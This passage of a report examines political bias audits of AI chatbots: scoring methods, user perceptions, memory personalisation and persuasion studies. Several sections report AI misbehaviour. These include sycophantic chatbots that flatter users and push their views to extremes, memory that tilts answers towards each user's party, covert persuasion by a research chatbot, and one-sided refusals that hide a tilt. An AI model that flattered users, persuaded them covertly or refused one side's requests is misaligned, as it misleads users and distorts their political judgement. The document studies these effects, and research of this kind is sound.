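The scoring itself leans left, however. One of the ten traits is "nuanced pragmatism", which counts as left-wing with a weight of 0.875. Another is "moral certainty", which counts as right-wing with a weight of 1. The judges' ratings convert to a scale from −10 to +10 for each trait. A response that weighed both sides perfectly, showed no moral certainty and was average on everything else would therefore score

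(10 × 0.875) + (−10 × −1) = +18.75

without favouring any left-wing policy. The researchers' own check found much the same thing. They gave the judges a deliberately balanced response, and it averaged +15.5. Most of the models averaged between +25 and +39, so they still came out left of the balanced response, but by much less than their scores suggest.

The method also can't separate a model's tendencies from those of the character it is playing. A model that invents a religious parent for the role may argue as that parent would, but answer differently when a user asks about school policy without any role-play.

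### Why the same developer's models get different results

OpenAI's and xAI's models appear in several of these audits, with very different results:

| Audit | Task | OpenAI's model | xAI's Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bruinsma and colleagues | Write about Swedish proposals | Mostly balanced text | More conservative than the other five models |
| The Washington Post | Answer in 30 words | Mostly left-leaning arguments only | Left more often than not |
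| Khetan and Khetan | Make decisions in a role-play | Left | Somewhat right, or near the centre |

The audits used different versions of the models, which could explain part of the difference in their results. The choice of parties for comparison could explain more. Bruinsma and colleagues compared the models with eight parties in Sweden, which has high taxes and generous welfare. They note that in a similar study in the United States, every model leaned towards the Democrats. A text in favour of public health care could therefore count as left-wing in an American audit but ordinary in a Swedish one.

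Audit results depend just as much on how neutrality is defined. The newspaper's test checked whether one answer gave both sides, whereas paired prompts test whether a model treats the two sides equally. Amayuelas and colleagues used 12,318 pairs, and their judge found equal treatment in 85.5% of them, but in only 60% to 75% on gender, immigration and climate change. A model can pass such a test and still take one side when the user hasn't asked for either. Whatever they wrote by default, the models in the Swedish study followed instructions to argue for a proposal in 83% to 93% of texts and instructions to argue against one in at least 97%.

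Refusals can create or hide a tilt. In a hypothetical audit, a model receives 100 requests for essays in favour of a higher minimum wage and 100 for essays against. It writes every essay in favour but refuses 40 of those against, and all the essays it writes are equally good. An auditor who leaves out refusals will find no tilt, while one who counts them as failures will find a gap of 40 percentage points. In the Swedish study, how refusals were counted made little difference because the models refused less than 1% of requests. It would matter much more in a questionnaire that some models mostly decline to answer.

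Wording alone can change the result of a small audit. When Amayuelas and colleagues asked for neutral passages, 88% of the variation in political position occurred among passages by the same model, in the same language and on the same topic. Most of this variation came from differences in the wording of the request. The result of an audit that uses only one wording may therefore depend more on that wording than on the model.

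Audit results also go out of date. Researchers collected 16 million answers from models about the 2024 US presidential election and found that the traits the models associated with each candidate shifted over time (Fortune, 2025). Because of this problem, the Swedish team recorded the exact version of each model and the dates when it collected the data.

Auditors often test models through an API, as the Swedish team and the Washington Post did. This bypasses the consumer app's system prompt, which may include instructions on even-handedness, as Anthropic's does. Ordinary users may therefore get more balanced answers than auditors do.

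### What audits reveal about developers' choices

Comparing developers' models on the same questions is more informative than any single score. In the Washington Post's test, Gemini presented both sides almost every time, while GPT-5.5 rarely did. Both are capable commercial models, so building one doesn't inevitably produce a strong lean in short answers. This is evidence against a severe technical trade-off between capability and neutrality, though it doesn't show what, if anything, Google gave up to get such balanced answers.

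Grok's results in Sweden also look deliberate. Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, told Chalmers University of Technology that Elon Musk has said he wants the model closer to his own political views. xAI's published instructions, some of which concerned politically incorrect claims, fit that explanation. But the audit shows only that Grok's texts differed from the others, and the evidence of intent comes from what Musk and xAI said or published.

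Without such evidence, it is easy to mistake an accidental bias for a deliberate one. Bladon and Bent point out that a company could accidentally give its model a preference for the company's own country while training it to be helpful or to refuse harmful requests. Lim and Röttger call their findings about American and Chinese developers purely descriptive, because the models also differ in their training data.

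The cause of a model's political bias may sometimes lie largely outside the company that developed it. Miyazaki and Hall created fictional Japanese voters and asked five models which party each voter should support, collecting 36,300 answers. When a voter held left-wing views, all five models converged on the Japanese Communist Party, even though other parties held identical positions on those issues. Miyazaki and Hall attribute this to the information environment. An auditor who tested only one of the models might have blamed its developer.

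Audits are even less able to distinguish crowding out from a technical trade-off. A company that neglected neutrality and one that could not improve it without losing accuracy could both release models that gave left-leaning arguments in 80% of their answers, and an auditor would give both models the same score. To tell the two cases apart, the auditor would need to know which tests the managers saw before the release, and would need a copy of each model from before and after any attempt to correct it.

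## What users perceive and what they are shown

Most outside audits collect a model's answers using accounts with no history and have another model score them. These audits can't show whether ordinary people would notice a slant or get the same answers as the auditor. To find out, some researchers have asked people to judge the answers, and others have collected answers from users' own accounts.

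### How Americans rate the answers

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 24 models from eight companies 30 political questions, on subjects such as school vouchers, birthright citizenship and the death penalty. They showed the answers to 10,007 Americans without naming the models. The participants compared answers head to head and made 180,126 judgements, or 18 each, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

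Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that, on 18 of the 30 questions, participants from both parties judged nearly all the models' answers to be left-leaning. Republicans saw a left lean in the models of all eight companies, while Democrats saw a weaker one in the models of seven. The Democrats' ratings are the more persuasive evidence, since Democrats had less reason to object to left-leaning answers.

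Participants perceived the strongest lean in OpenAI's models, four times that of Google's. xAI's models came second, despite the company's stated commitment to unbiased output. Average ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. Hall reports in the Free Systems essay that Grok had the strongest perceived lean in a later round, which covered models released by late summer 2025. A year after that, the Swedish audit found a newer Grok more conservative than its rivals, so a model's reputation can quickly go out of date.

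In one answer, a model from Alibaba wrote that the United States should abolish the death penalty because it gives people no second chance. The answer did not mention victims' families or whether the penalty deters murder. Participants rated it left-leaning, so people can notice a one-sided choice of arguments. But they were comparing answers, which makes an omission easier to spot than it is for a user who sees only one.

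### What an instruction to be neutral achieved

The researchers also instructed models to answer neutrally. Polarization Research Lab reports that participants, particularly Republicans, then saw less slant, and that they were more satisfied with the answers. Harrison reports that they were also more likely to trust the neutral answers and to consider using the model that wrote them. The researchers describe this greater willingness to use the model as a modest rise in interest among Republicans.

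This matters commercially because the argument for crowding out depends on buyers being unable to see neutrality and so unwilling to pay for it. If users can see some of it and prefer it, a company has a reason to provide it. A modest reward may justify adding a few sentences to a system prompt, which costs almost nothing, but it may not justify months of work on training data. The participants also only said what they might do, and none had to pay for a model or give up one they already used.

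Neutral answers contained more words such as "balance", "careful", "complex" and "sides". A developer who wanted better ratings could add such words and change little else. At least one neutral answer, a Google model's on the death penalty, also gave strong arguments for both positions. But the ratings alone don't show how much of the improvement came from the arguments rather than the tone.

### Whether users prefer agreement to balance

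Hall's later results suggest that users prefer chatbot answers without a slant, contrary to the common assumption that they want agreement. Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers much higher in quality when they perceived no slant. Republicans rated right-leaning answers higher than Democrats did, and Democrats rated left-leaning answers higher than Republicans did, but both groups liked unslanted answers best. Hall discloses paid work for Meta on unrelated matters.

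Other experiments seem to show the opposite. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, by Steve Rathje and colleagues, reports three experiments with 3,285 people. According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are better than average*, the first used GPT-4o to discuss gun control, and the second used GPT-5 to discuss abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. People consistently preferred chatbots that agreed with them to chatbots that challenged them. After brief conversations with an agreeing chatbot, their views were more extreme and they were more certain of them.

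People also like flattery outside politics. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, 2025) reports experiments with 2,405 people about personal conflicts. Participants trusted and preferred the flattering models, rated flattering answers as higher quality, and were more inclined to return for advice on similar topics.

People also tend to pick sources that share their political leaning. In the second experiment in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, 293 adults saw examples of the news outlets used by a left-leaning and a right-leaning fact-checking chatbot, then chose between the two. Among liberals, 88.8% chose the left-leaning chatbot, as did 75.4% of moderates, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

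These results conflict less than they appear to, because the participants had different options. Rathje's preference result compares agreement with challenge, and the fact-checking experiment offered a left or right option but no neutral one. When Stray and colleagues compared agreement with balance directly, balanced answers were almost as popular. So people clearly prefer agreement to challenge, but they usually prefer it to balance only slightly, and in Hall's data not at all.

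Rathje also found that people saw chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased and those that disagreed as highly biased. This is a bigger problem for Hall's conclusion, because some of the answers that Hall's participants rated as unslanted may have been answers they agreed with. Agreement can't explain all the ratings, since Democrats recognised a left-leaning slant in many models, but its possible influence makes a stated preference for neutrality less reassuring.

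Rathje and colleagues also found that the agreeing chatbots' one-sided facts made people's views more extreme, while their validation made the conversation enjoyable. A developer might therefore be able to present both sides' facts in a warm tone and lose few users, though that combination would need to be tested separately.

### What approval rewards when answers are personal

Suppose a developer trains a model on users' ratings, as OpenAI did in the GPT-4o update it withdrew. Half the users are on each side of an issue. They give 0.75 to an answer that argues their own side and 0.69 to a balanced one, which is close to what Stray and colleagues found, and 0.45 (an invented figure) to an answer that argues the other side. The average ratings would be:

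one partisan answer for everybody = (0.75 + 0.45) ÷ 2 = 0.60

one balanced answer for everybody = 0.69

a different partisan answer for each side = 0.75

When a model can't tell who is asking, balanced answers get the best ratings, so training for high ratings can favour neutrality. The same training goal can undermine neutrality in a chatbot that remembers its users, because the chatbot gets the best ratings by telling users on each side what they already believe.

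ChatGPT uses earlier conversations to adapt its answers to each user, even when the user hasn't asked it to remember anything in particular.

### The Princeton audit

Just before the 2026 midterm elections, researchers at Princeton University tested how this memory affects political answers. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) gives their preliminary results. From October 31 to November 3, they recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, five states with competitive Senate races.

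Participants first described their politics to the researchers, who did not pass this on to ChatGPT. The participants then installed a browser extension that sent questions to ChatGPT through their own accounts. The questions covered the Senate candidates' positions on issues, the administration (for example, how tariffs had affected the country), and local election news. Some were requests for advice, such as whom to vote for in Texas if the cost of living matters most.

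The extension asked each question twice with memory on and twice with memory off. The repetition was necessary because ChatGPT varies its answers even when nothing else changes. Two model judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, then rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). They saw the four answers together in random order, without knowing which ones had used memory. The researchers calculated

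memory effect = average gap between answers in different settings − average gap between answers in the same setting

For example, suppose the answers with memory score −1.5 and −1, and those without it score −0.5 and 0. The four gaps between settings are 1, 1.5, 0.5 and 1, an average of 1. The gap within each setting is 0.5. The memory effect is therefore 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 points.

The real effect was much smaller, about 0.1 points, or 0.12 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the ratings vary). It was largest for questions about news. Memory also moved answers towards the user's party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. If the shift was similar for both parties, the answers given to a typical Democrat and a typical Republican moved about 0.2 standard deviations further apart.

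The judges found an outright endorsement in only 2 of ChatGPT's 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. The researchers found no substantial differences in tone or sources, and think the slant comes from what the answers emphasise. Answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often, according to a passage that Tameez (2026) quotes for Nieman Lab.

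Individual answers could change much more than the average. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off. With memory on, the answer recommended the Democratic candidate and scored −3. A Republican in Ohio who cared most about prescription drug prices got an answer rated −1.5 with memory off and 0 with it on.

In the Ohio case, memory made the answer more neutral. The project describes its main result as an increase in partisan slant, but its formula measures how much memory changes the slant, not how far the final answer is from neutral. If ChatGPT leans left by default, moving its answers towards the user's side would tend to increase the slant for Democrats and reduce it for Republicans.

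The sample is also small, and people willing to install such an extension may not be typical users. Both judges were models, and Hall has found that models' ratings of slant often differ from people's. But the audit may understate personalisation, because chatbots can often see a user's full name and approximate location even with memory off. The researchers also wrote all the questions that participants sent. In ordinary use, Democrats and Republicans would word their questions differently, which could make the answers they receive differ more.

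### Why a blank account can miss this

An auditor who tests a model through an API has no user history. Suppose the average political slant of a model's answers is −0.5 for Democrats, +0.5 for Republicans and 0 for users with no history. The auditor will measure 0 and report that the model is neutral, although few real users receive neutral answers. Paired prompts also miss this, because they vary the political side of the request but not who makes it.

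The answers a blank account gets may not fall midway between those given to left-leaning and conservative users. For *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), researchers gave ChatGPT political statements through its memory and custom instructions, then asked it eight questions on other subjects. ChatGPT adapted its answers to the politics it inferred. Without those statements, its answers most resembled those for left-leaning users, so an audit from a blank account would describe a conservative's experience less well than a left-leaning user's.

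Auditors can get closer to what users are shown by inventing users. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) used scripted users who were identical except for a randomly assigned political identity, which they revealed before asking a question. On contentious topics, Claude refused most users but engaged more with conservatives, without adopting their views. Grok accommodated conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers. The chatbots did accommodate users on a harmless subject, pineapple on pizza. In the study of the 2024 election that Fortune described, models also changed their answers when users wrote "I am a Democrat". But auditors can more easily imitate a user who announces a party than one whose politics a chatbot infers from months of conversation.

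Memory makes a chatbot more useful and its political answers less uniform. A developer could at least partly separate these effects by stopping the chatbot from using memory for political questions, much as the participants did by switching it off. This might make some answers less relevant, for example to a nurse who asks how a health bill would affect hospital staff. The Princeton audit didn't measure usefulness, so the size of any loss is unknown.

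### Whether a tilted model changes minds

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Democrats and Republicans talk to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, without telling them about the bias. In one task, participants acted as a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the model and then revised it.

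Democrats who talked to the conservative model cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and welfare by 2.7, and gave the money to veterans and public safety. Republicans who talked to the liberal model moved about as much in the opposite direction, including a 6.6-point cut to public safety.

The other task was about obscure subjects, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. On subjects that conservatives usually support, the conservative model moved Democrats to the right compared with the neutral model, multiplying the odds of a larger rightward shift by about 2.7 (a log-odds coefficient of 0.98). On subjects that liberals usually support, the liberal model had no more effect than the neutral one, which itself moved people to the left.

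Only 54% of the participants who talked to a biased model recognised the bias, and those who did were influenced about as much as the rest. That comparison is weak, because the researchers could not randomly assign participants to notice the bias. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports that a model persuades people less when they think it is biased. In that study, Republicans read a warning that chatbots learn from left-leaning material, and Democrats read that they learn from right-leaning material.

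Fisher and colleagues used an old model and measured only immediate effects. Their participants also had to discuss the subject, which people rarely do by choice. In one week of September 2026, only about 5.75% of US conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues, according to figures that Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) cite in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

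Researchers built their own chatbot and let people use it normally for four weeks. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these users to groups for another eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot quietly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody, whenever it could do so naturally in conversation. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

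Eight weeks of quiet argument about basic income from a chatbot shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. The researchers estimate that these shifts would equal 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no vote, though the 1-point shift is too small to distinguish from zero. In the eight-week group, the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of people never encountered the subject. Among those who did receive its argument, the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations.

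The experiment covered one issue, on which few people have firm views, and the researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions. They expect even smaller effects on more polarised issues, but a company that retrained its model could make it more persuasive. An ordinary political tilt also differs from either treatment, because it can affect a model's answers on many subjects at once and those answers aren't meant to change anybody's mind. Together, the two experiments suggest that a tilt matters most when somebody asks a model about an unfamiliar issue, and that such conversations are fairly rare.

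Velez and colleagues also found a commercial disadvantage to quiet argument. People in the quiet-argument group were 0.12 standard deviations more likely to call the chatbot biased and 0.11 less inclined to keep using it, though they sent about as many messages as other participants while the researchers were paying them. But this chatbot always argued against its users. Given Rathje's results, one that quietly agreed with them might not have the same disadvantage.

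### When to trust perceptions

Perceived slant is the bias people report in an answer, while measured tilt is the bias a tester finds by comparing answers with one another or with established facts. A chatbot that agrees with its users may seem fair even though it is tilted, and Hall suspects that one that simply states facts may seem biased.

Users' perceptions are the better standard for questions of value, such as whether to keep the death penalty, because no fact settles what a neutral answer would be. Stray's maximum equal approval relies on users' perceptions for this reason. They also better predict whether people will trust or buy a product.

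Judging a model by how neutral users perceive it to be can reward false balance on questions of fact. In February 2024, a user asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had done more harm to society, and it replied that this was for each person to decide. Google soon corrected the fault. Hall argues that developers should test separately whether a model can tell questions of evidence from questions of value.

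Measurement is also necessary when users can't see the tilt, such as when a model omits research, refuses only the other side's requests or adapts its answer to the user's politics. A company that tracked only approval would count an adapted answer as a success. To catch such answers, the company could remove the user's personal details, show the answer to people from the other party and ask whether they think it is fair. Hall considers large surveys too expensive to run regularly, but a company could do this with a small sample of answers before each release.
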